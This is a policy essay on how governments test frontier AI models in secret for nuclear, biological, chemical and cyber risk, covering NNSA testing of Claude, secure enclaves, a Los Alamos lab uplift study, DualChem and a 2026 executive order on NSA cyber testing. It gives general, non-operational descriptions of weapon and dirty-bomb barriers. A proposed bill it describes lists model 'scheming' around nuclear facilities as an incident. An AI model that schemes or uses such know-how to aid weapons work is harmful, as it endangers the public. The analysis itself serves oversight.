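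An agency can avoid much of the delay by approving the hosting system once and treating each new model as an update. This seems to work in practice. When the Pentagon was phasing out Claude in 2026, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes. New models still need some security check, but an agency with an approved system has no good reason to test last year's model.

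Computing power is a harder limit to overcome, because an agency can't rent chips from the public cloud for a secret test. Trask and colleagues describe frontier models as growing beyond trillions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. Agent tests require even more computing power, since one task may take hundreds of steps and testers want to repeat it many times.

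Classified capacity for AI appears to have been short. In December 2025 the NNSA asked companies for information on classified environments for building and running AI, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025). More capacity is coming, but mostly for purposes other than testing. The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for operational use. Testers may have to wait for machines that are meant first for soldiers and scientists.

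### Test sessions and the review of outputs

UK AISI designs and reviews its tests, and drafts the format of the final report, before it starts setting up the model. It then tests in tiers. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, closer manual testing takes another one to two weeks, and full red-teaming by experts can take several more. If a model triggers every tier in turn, testing could easily use up a 30-day window.

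Grading also needs planning on a classified system. UK AISI uses language models to grade open-ended answers against an expert's marking scheme. If the scheme is classified, the grading model has to run inside the cleared facility too, where it uses some of the same scarce chips as the model being tested.

UK AISI also asks for regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best. In a classified test, those staff need clearances and a need to know. If the model crashes during a session, the error log may contain part of a secret question, so the testers can't email it to the company, and the engineer who could read it may have no clearance. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI engineers are cleared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research and development centres,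 privately run institutions that work for the government under long-term agreements, because several already have secure facilities and technical staff. That would help with buildings and security experts, but less with knowledge of a company's unreleased model, which hardly anyone outside the company has.

After the session, an authorized official has to decide which parts of the transcripts are classified. Until then, the testers presumably treat every answer as classified, including innocuous ones. The only public evidence of this step is in Anthropic's account of how the NNSA wrote its list of nuclear risk indicators at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Writing a new document for uncleared readers is probably much easier than removing classified information from thousands of pages of transcripts.

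### Removing the model

A company is unlikely to get back the disk that held its weights, because a disk that has been inside a classified system normally becomes classified. The agency would wipe or destroy it, and the company would have to accept the agency's assurance that no copy of the weights remains. The government keeps the prompts and answers.

Deleting the model soon after testing protects the company but weakens the evidence. If someone later finds a mistake in the marking scheme, testers can regrade the old answers but can't ask the model new questions. Keeping a sealed copy for a fixed period might be a sensible compromise. No agency has said publicly whether it does this.

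### Secrecy in both directions

Governments must keep their questions and answer keys from the company, and the company wants to protect its weights, its code and its users' conversations. Running a separate copy of the model in a classified cloud addresses much of this because the copy has no connection to the company's customers. When company secrets do reach the government, UK AISI limits access to named groups of staff and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release test.

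The two sides have trouble when they need to check something together. Anthropic and the NNSA wanted to know whether a new filter could tell dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, but the NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge and Anthropic couldn't share its users' chats. So the NNSA supplied example prompts that it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. This let them test the filter without sharing restricted data, though Anthropic found real conversations messier than the artificial ones.

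The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do a particularly poor job of protecting the evaluator's secrets. Secure enclaves are the most promising technical answer. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test in one works roughly like this:

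1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The company and the evaluator each check the fingerprint against the software they agreed on.
3. The company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results, and shuts down.

An early trial by Anthropic and the British institute in 2024 used only public stand-ins, the old model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. Evaluators put unreleased questions to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and Google could not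 see the questions.

This was an advance, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, report that some of Google's private code stayed in the enclave without full inspection, and that Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. The model was also small enough to run on a single H100. They found that the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing.

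Encryption on a commercial cloud would probably not be enough for classified questions, because officials would still have to approve that cloud for secret information. Enclaves may be more useful inside a cleared facility, where they could hide the weights from the facility's own administrators. That might persuade a nervous company to send its best model.

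## Nuclear and radiological testing

Nuclear and radiological risk covers several different threats. A government might want a full nuclear weapon, while a terrorist group might want a crude one or just want to spread radioactive material. Attackers might also rob or sabotage a nuclear site. The need for secret knowledge is a serious obstacle to some of these and hardly matters for others, so the case for testing in secret also varies.

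### What an attacker would need

A government that wants a nuclear weapon needs both a design and plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either material takes large plants, specialised equipment and usually years of work. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on these plants and only a small share at Los Alamos, where its scientists designed the bombs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explore how AI might affect the spread of nuclear weapons. In the model, AI quickly speeds up design work, but physics and the rate at which a country can produce material put hard limits on how much it helps.

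Nuclear secrets still matter to a state because they cover production as well as design. A country whose enrichment plant is working poorly might gain more from a model that can find the fault than from one that can sketch a warhead.

A terrorist group has almost no chance of making its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so it would have to steal or buy some. It could use a cruder device than a state would accept, and much of the physics has been public for decades. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb using only public information. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory thought credible. But they had doctorates in physics and did not have to build the bomb. A model might help a less educated group get closer to such a design, but the group would still have to steal or buy the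 material.

Spreading radioactive material takes the least knowledge. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) explains that a dirty bomb combines conventional explosives with radioactive material. It causes no nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories worldwide use radioactive sources and sometimes lose track of them. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took one from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was, and the radiation killed four people. An attacker's main difficulty is probably getting strong enough material without being caught. A model could offer practical advice, but very little of it would be secret.

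Theft and sabotage depend on knowing how a particular site guards its material, or which of its systems an attacker would have to tamper with to cause a large release of radiation. That information may be secret even though it involves no weapons physics. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for major AI developers, consulted nuclear security experts about these threats. According to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the experts considered the most severe outcomes to be theft of material that could go into a weapon and sabotage that seriously harms people and the environment.

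The case for classified testing is strongest for weapon design and the production of nuclear material, because the correct answers are often Restricted Data. Testers could use unclassified questions for most testing on dirty bombs. Testing on attacks against nuclear sites would require some protected information, but guards and plant engineers would know more of it than weapons designers do. The NNSA has not said how it divides its testing among these threats.

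### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024 in a pilot programme that was due to run until February 2025. The agency tested Claude 3 Sonnet first, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

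The testing continued after the pilot, and in August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations and on a filter for nuclear conversations. It said then that the partnership had begun in April 2024, but has since dated it to February 2024. Perhaps the two sides reached an agreement in February and began testing in April.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on the NNSA for them. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information.

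It is unclear from this whether the NNSA tested Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic described a continuing partnership "to evaluate our AI models", but gave no date, length or model version for any test. In the same card, it reported that CAISI had red-teamed Opus 4.6 for biological risk over one week. Similar detail about the NNSA's testing would be useful to readers and would probably not help anyone build a bomb.

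It is also hard to tell what Anthropic concluded from the NNSA's work. The company sets its safeguards by thresholds that treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together:

- A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons.
- It reaches the higher one if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

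Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the safeguards for the lower threshold and judged that the model did not reach the higher one. To support this judgement, it published about a dozen pages of biology trials and scores, but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. This gap matters most at the higher threshold, because nuclear secrets matter most to states. Anthropic says the NNSA's results help it develop safeguards, but does not say whether they affected its decision about the threshold.

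### What other developers report

OpenAI has published more about its nuclear evaluations, but the ones it described were unclassified. In 2024, it recruited nine radiological and nuclear experts to question a version of its o1 model without safety refusals. It also used two multiple-choice tests, one with 222 questions on nuclear engineering and nonproliferation and one with 87 that required expert knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations. OpenAI reported that the released version of o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20% on the 222-question test.

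These scores at least show outsiders what the company measured. But the longer test covered topics from radiation detection and reactor physics to weapon design, so a higher total could come entirely from harmless topics. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model could help with the steps that only weapons scientists know to be difficult.

Nuclear risk was less prominent in OpenAI's reporting by 2026. In the summary of its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI rated them High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement, but gave no nuclear rating. The models may still have been tested for nuclear risk, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have agreements with the Commerce Department's centre, which can bring in Energy Department experts. No public list seems to show which agency has tested which model, so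 Anthropic remains the one clear case of a developer that names the NNSA as its tester.

### How much testing the government can do

The Department of Energy leads nuclear and radiological testing through the NNSA, and says it also coordinates the government's assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. The NNSA does not appear to have published its staffing or budget for testing.

The best public evidence comes from a funding award. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to replace outdated computer systems, is giving the NNSA $28,372,000 for a project that started in December 2025. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, the money covers three pieces of work:

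- FireGuard, a wildfire monitoring activity, will use machine learning to trace the edges of fires automatically, so that analysts no longer have to draw the maps from scratch.
- Turbo FRMAC, a desktop program for assessing radiological incidents, will move to the cloud, where other emergency software can exchange data with it.
- The NNSA will get better infrastructure to build, deploy and test AI models for nuclear security.

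Only the AI infrastructure has much to do with testing frontier models, and that money must also pay for AI that the NNSA builds for its own use. The fund does not give a separate figure for the infrastructure. At the fund's last published count, the NNSA had committed $7,788,750, or about 27% of the total.

The award's project description lists limited AI infrastructure among the NNSA's "critical vulnerabilities" because it prevents the rapid evaluation of models for nuclear threats. Almost two years after the tests of Claude began, the agency in charge of testing models for these threats did not have enough computer systems to do it quickly. The NNSA has since launched a cloud for Restricted Data, which should help, but it has not said how much of the cloud is available for testing.

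In July 2026 Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, in the House. It would direct the NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the national laboratories would run the tests. Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide access and technical information. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, for seven years in all.

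This is a much narrower bill than the one from Hawley and Blumenthal, and it fits the laboratories' expertise better. It still goes well beyond weapon design. The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident", as listed in KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), takes in these events:

- a model giving technical help that is likely to serve someone who is unlawfully developing or acquiring a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
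- a model generating Restricted Data
- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gaining access to such a system or interfering with it
- scheming by a model in connection with nuclear weapons, materials or facilities

Under this definition, a model could cause an incident by producing Restricted Data that is of no practical use to anyone. Counting such cases may be sensible as a warning sign, but the number of incidents would then be a poor measure of danger. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the Deseret News that the bill was about research and was "not putting guardrails on it".

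### Whether AI adds much to the danger

Sceptics doubt that language models make nuclear weapons much easier to get, and some also doubt that the NNSA's tests would detect such an effect.

The first doubt rests mostly on the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, agrees that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than dangerous knowledge. This is convincing for terrorist groups, which can't build a bomb without the material, however good their design. A better chatbot wouldn't change that unless it also helped them steal the material.

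This argument is less convincing for a state. Producing material involves a long series of engineering problems, and much of what a new programme lacks is the experience to solve them. If a model can help to fix machinery, choose between suppliers or spot an error in a calculation, it also eases the material bottleneck. The programme would still need buildings, ore and electricity, so the physical limits described in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* still apply. But if it took six years instead of ten, other governments would have much less time to discover and stop it.

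A second doubt is whether there is anything for a test to find. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked in WIRED whether Anthropic's precautions would work. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of the views of Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon is "both a magic trick and security theater", because Claude may never have had any nuclear secrets to reveal.

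If she is right, a clean test result is hard to interpret, because testers could get the same result by asking excellent questions and finding no danger or by asking poor questions of a model that had nothing dangerous to reveal. Meanwhile, the company can tell customers and politicians that government nuclear experts have examined its model, and nobody outside can ask how thorough they were.

The NNSA could train a copy of a model on some classified material inside a cleared facility and see whether the agency's test questions bring that material out. If they did, finding nothing in the ordinary model would be much stronger evidence that it lacks such knowledge. The NNSA may already do something like this, but it has not said so publicly.

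Khlaaf's argument does not cover a model that works out a secret by reasoning, a possibility that has become harder to dismiss. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* points out that large models can generate novel proofs, reaction mechanisms and algorithmic shortcuts. In one of its six scenarios, AI levels off at the standard of a capable graduate student, but the paper warns that original scientific insight could take it far beyond that. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to such insight because a model can't check its ideas against experiments that only governments have carried out. But it can still do calculations, which took the Livermore physicists a long way.

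The NNSA and Anthropic defend the tests mainly by arguing that nobody else can do them. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that the agency was "uniquely situated" to do such evaluations. Smith also said that testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks was a national security imperative. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, argued that the work would help developers build stronger safeguards. Anthropic later added that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, and that the risk is hard for a private company to assess alone because weapons information is sensitive.

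These are good reasons to run the tests, since the cost is small next to the possible harm and the government would want to know early if a model began to work out things it shouldn't. They give outsiders less reason to feel reassured. Smith and Favaro explained why the NNSA is the right tester, but that doesn't show whether it tested thoroughly or what it found. From the public evidence, an outsider can probably conclude little more than that the government is paying attention to the problem.

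### Testing the security of nuclear sites instead

At workshops the Frontier Model Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, experts warned that progress on nuclear risk is hard without deep expertise and highly classified information. In a January 2026 paper, the Forum suggested avoiding some of the secrecy by studying an earlier stage, the physical and computer security of civilian nuclear material and facilities. Researchers would test whether AI makes it easier to steal material or sabotage a plant, and would not study weapon design.

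Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. Material that could go into a weapon gets the strictest protection. Security also depends partly on keeping some facts hard to find, such as building layouts and shipment times. The experts at the workshops thought AI might weaken security by piecing together public information, helping to plan an attack, or producing convincing false messages to deceive staff.

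The concern about public information resembles the classification system's rule on compilations. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety. That openness carried less risk when a person had to request documents and read them one at a time. A model can collect and compare far more documents, which may expose a weakness that no single document reveals.

The proposal also has the practical advantage of working against an attacker with any model. Better security at a nuclear site helps even if the attacker has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, whereas a refusal built into Claude works only against people who use Claude.

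The Forum acknowledges that much of the important information about security procedures and weak points at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified, and that developers struggle to design good tests without it. It wants to develop evaluations that use no such information, though its paper does not yet include one. One way to do this might be to test models on an invented plant, with made-up plans and staff, which experts could make realistic without describing any real site.

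The proposal also leaves out states that make their own nuclear material. Such a state does not need to break into a plant, and it is the actor most likely to benefit from secret design knowledge. Research on site security could therefore add to the NNSA's testing but not replace it. The Forum, which represents AI developers, suggests that stress-testing and strengthening nuclear sites may deserve more attention than testing the models. That would move some of the work from its members to the nuclear industry. The argument may still be right, since the material is what an attacker most needs.

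The Forum leaves open who should pay for extra protection and what form it should take. Developers could add filters or remove some information from a model's training data, although the Forum says it is still uncertain how well removal works. Nuclear operators could publish less, but this would somewhat limit public scrutiny of their safety. Some of the research may also remain unpublished. The Forum warns on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that publications in this area could spread dangerous information or draw attention to dangerous ideas, and says it will release material only after expert review.

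## Chemical and biological testing

Pathogens are harder for governments to guard than plutonium and enriched uranium because they occur in nature, and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment for growing and altering them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that one of the main barriers for a novice is a lack of skill in carrying out complicated procedures. Biological testers therefore mainly need to know whether a model can teach that skill. They can often study this with harmless materials and published science.

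### Why these fields have fewer secrets

In biology and chemistry, the government can generally classify only the work that its own laboratories and contractors do, as the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* explained in 2004. The main exception is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the government had no part in the work. Such an order might cover a new way to make a toxic chemical, but not a company's finding about its own model.

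In 1985, President Reagan made it federal policy to keep government-funded basic research as open as possible and to use formal classification where secrecy was necessary. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2006) described the same approach.

Governments keep some secrets in these fields, mainly assessments of what particular states or groups can do, gaps in defences, and details of old weapons programmes. Unlike in nuclear testing, where the answers are often secret, the secret in a biology or chemistry test may well be the question itself. For example, asking a model how to get a certain chemical past a certain detector could reveal that officials worry about that detector, even if the answer is ordinary chemistry.

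The harm from a chemical depends on how much of it an attacker can make and spread, whereas a contagious pathogen multiplies by itself. An evaluation that misses a dangerous ability could therefore lead to much greater harm in biology than in chemistry.

### What government laboratories can add

Testers who write questions from textbooks will probably cover the steps that textbooks explain well, but real attempts often fail for other reasons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Intelligence agencies presumably know of other failures that aren't public. If a model can identify the mistake that stopped a real group, that is better evidence of uplift than a high score on a biology exam.

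Government laboratories also have space for experiments that would be too dangerous or too revealing for a university. The Department of Homeland Security has run two such laboratories in Maryland: the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which can handle the most dangerous pathogens, and the Chemical Security Analysis Center. Neither appears to have published a test of a frontier model. The department gave President Biden a report in 2024 on how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it was a policy review.

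The Energy Department was doing some red-teaming of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by late 2024. When it asked for advice on FASST, a plan to build scientific AI models partly from its classified data, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) included suggestions for that red-teaming in its reply. The department doesn't seem to have published any chemical or biological results. It also hasn't published the roadmap or pilot project for classified testing that Biden's memorandum required by mid-2025. The clearest public sign of government biological testing on a named model is still CAISI's week of red-teaming Claude Opus 4.6.

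The essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a public catalogue lists more than a thousand specialised models trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. It suggests that classified work on them may also be scarce, because several types are still so new.

### The Los Alamos experiment

The best-documented biological study by a national laboratory is unclassified. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced in July that it would work with OpenAI to test whether GPT-4o could help people carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks. Earlier work had found that GPT-4 gave people a mild uplift, but only on written tasks. OpenAI said the new study would use the model's vision and voice. The laboratory's announcement described the participants as experts, but Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024)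 described someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology.

The study that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 used novices and a different model, o1. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use o1. The task took three days:

1. Put a small ring of DNA carrying the gene for proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, and grow them overnight.
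2. Pick out a colony that has taken up the DNA, grow more of it, and trigger production of the protein.
3. Collect the cells for a machine that can detect proinsulin.

This was a proxy test, meant to be an unclassified substitute for something researchers can't test openly. The steps resembled ones a malicious person might need, but nothing in the experiment was dangerous. Participants who failed could try again.

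| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Machine detected proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are weak evidence of uplift. If four of the ten people were going to succeed on the first attempt whatever help they had, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, and the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

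Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say only that its results are consistent with uplift. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, a short progress report from Los Alamos National Laboratory in July 2025, overstates the findings by saying they show ways AI can raise novices' skills.

In early trials, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The volunteers also found the video and voice distracting and mostly used text instead. Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. The researchers suggest that a model could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. This might hinder an attacker, but would also hinder many students.

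Such studies take weeks or months, so nobody can run one for every new model. By the time this one came out, o1 was about a year old. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large studies to find exactly where models help, then building automated tests for those points, which anyone could run on each new release.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a later, much larger trial outside government, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, although the group with AI did better in 16 of 17 comparisons. The advantage is clearer on written tasks relevant to biosecurity, where *LLM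 Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models beat novices with only the internet.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up only through practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) found another in the transcripts from the Active Site trial. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and newer models gave better advice. This makes the trial much less reassuring, because novices' lack of practice may remain a barrier for years, but bad advice disappears as models improve.

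### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests for AI, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. It was the first benchmark from an agreement that Scale signed with the Commerce Department's centre in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Government experts helped set the scope and question categories.

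*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions. Chemists with advanced degrees wrote most of them, and PhD-level experts then reviewed the set. The questions cover designing, making and purifying molecules, checking the result, and managing information. Each question could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

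Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% by themselves and about 48% with a model's help. Their assisted score was no higher than the average model's, so they may have added little of their own. Sehwag didn't specify in the announcement whether the unaided participants could use the internet. If they couldn't, internet access alone might have produced some of the gain.

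The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. But every question also had a legitimate use, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the models' ratings of how serious a risk was matched the experts' only weakly, and that, as Sehwag told FedScoop, the models weren't more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

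Scale published the design and the scores but held back the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions had to be ones the models had never seen. That is a scientific reason for secrecy and doesn't require classification. But the government has to trust Scale, which also does business with AI developers. Meta, which develops AI itself, bought a large stake in Scale in 2025.

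The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests suggests a more general way to divide information about a test. Some would go to everyone, some to trusted experts and agencies, and some only to the people who have to act on it. DualChem fits this scheme fairly well, although it covers chemistry rather than biology.

| Part of the test | DualChem | Suggested readers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, method and type of participant | Published | Everyone |
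| Overall scores | Published | Everyone, unless they reveal a serious danger |
| Example question | Sehwag described one in general terms | Everyone, with dangerous details removed |
| Full set of questions | Held back | Developers, testers and security officials who need it |
| Ways to exploit a particular model | Only a general pattern published | Those responsible for fixing it, until they have done so or a set time has passed |

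A national laboratory could write a second, classified set of questions based on intelligence about real groups, then run the same models on both it and DualChem. If the models that did best on DualChem also did best on the classified questions, outsiders could treat the public scores as a reasonable guide to the danger. A sanitised summary would only need to report how closely the two sets of scores matched. CAISSI hasn't said whether it has tried this.

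### Whether to classify more of this testing

The case for secrecy has strengthened as models have improved, because the questions that are still useful for testing are increasingly ones that could teach an attacker something. Epoch AI found that multiple-choice and similar benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that models quickly reach top scores on the public ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that testers now learn little from many tasks. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk.

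Government testers can also detect abilities that a public test would miss. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that some new models score lower than older ones because they refuse risky questions, even though models are still improving on the questions they answer. An agency that has a model with reduced safeguards can measure the abilities that refusals hide, and may have good reason not to publish an alarming result.

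Secrecy shuts out most of the people who could find mistakes. Few biologists have clearances, and the National Academies found that the field had little tradition of working with security agencies. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that scientists should ask what each one measured and what claims the result supports. Turner (2026), who spent years on government biodefence work, examines how far current tests are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. A classified programme would struggle to hear from critics like these.

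The discovery of bad advice in the Active Site transcripts shows the value of outside scrutiny. If the trial had been classified, officials might have kept believing that novices mainly lacked practice, and underestimated the next generation of models. The researchers who found the problem needed access to the transcripts, but others didn't necessarily need it. Sharing sensitive records with a few qualified outsiders can bring much of the benefit of openness.

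The classification rules favour openness. The text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* forbids officials to classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need, although nobody can enforce this in court. Under that standard, officials could justify classifying questions that reveal intelligence or a gap in defences, but they would find it much harder to justify classifying a study like the one at Los Alamos.

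Voluntary review before publication, as in cryptography, is a possible compromise. In the 1980s the government tried to make cryptographers submit their papers to the NSA before publication. It gave up, and many cryptographers then began submitting them voluntarily. The National Academies doubted that this would work for biology, partly because biologists publish far more research. The American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals published 6,000 papers a year at the time, compared with about 20 in the leading cryptography journal. But only a small group of researchers tests AI models for biological risk, so an agency could probably read their papers in advance without much delay. The agency couldn't compel them to take part, so it would have to offer them something useful, such as cleared experts' comments on their questions.

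## Cyber testing by the National Security Agency

Hacking tests are easier to grade than questions about weapon design, because any competent security engineer can tell whether a model broke into the test computer. But the government's main cyber test is secret, and so is the score at which a model becomes a matter of national security. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the basis for both.

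### Why the order came when it did

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that models like Mythos can find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic hadn't set out to build a hacking tool. It delayed the public release and gave a preview version to 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could patch the flaws before criminals and foreign governments found them. OpenAI and other developers soon had models with similar abilities, according to Defense One.

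By May the NSA was testing Mythos, and officials were arguing over who should evaluate such models in future. According to a Washington Post report cited by Defense One (2026), the White House had proposed an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce Department officials were resisting. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like aspects of it".

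That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, while the order he signed in June gives it up to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said that companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The order leaves the NSA with at most a third of the testing time proposed in the draft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in May that a lack of chips was already hampering the NSA, the CIA and other agencies in testing or using the newest models on classified cloud networks.

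### What section 3 provides

The order appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a testing system, in consultation with the White House and NIST. For a developer that takes part, the steps would run roughly like this:

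1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess its "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmarking process.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the War Department.
4. Officials share the assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
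5. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property.
6. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department about designation, although the department helped design the system and its testing centre already evaluates commercial models. The director also doesn't have to follow the advice of those who must be consulted. The text assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a phrase about setting the threshold, so the words could refer to the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Defense One and the law firm Ropes & Gray read them as giving the director the decision on models.

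"As appropriate" lets officials decide whether to tell a developer its model's score, the threshold, both or neither. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it normally would for a federal standard.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government therefore gets access first, the partners second and the public last. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage lasts. For a model like Mythos, that stage may well do more good than the government's, because software makers and hospitals need time to fix what the model finds. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access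 to covered models where appropriate, so designation marks a model as useful for defence as well as dangerous.

The choice of partners could matter commercially. Ropes & Gray expects a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before others. A bank with early access could repair its software while its competitors were still exposed.

Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and another part of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order doesn't say what should happen if the NSA thinks a model is too dangerous to release at the end of its 30 days.

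### What a cyber benchmark measures

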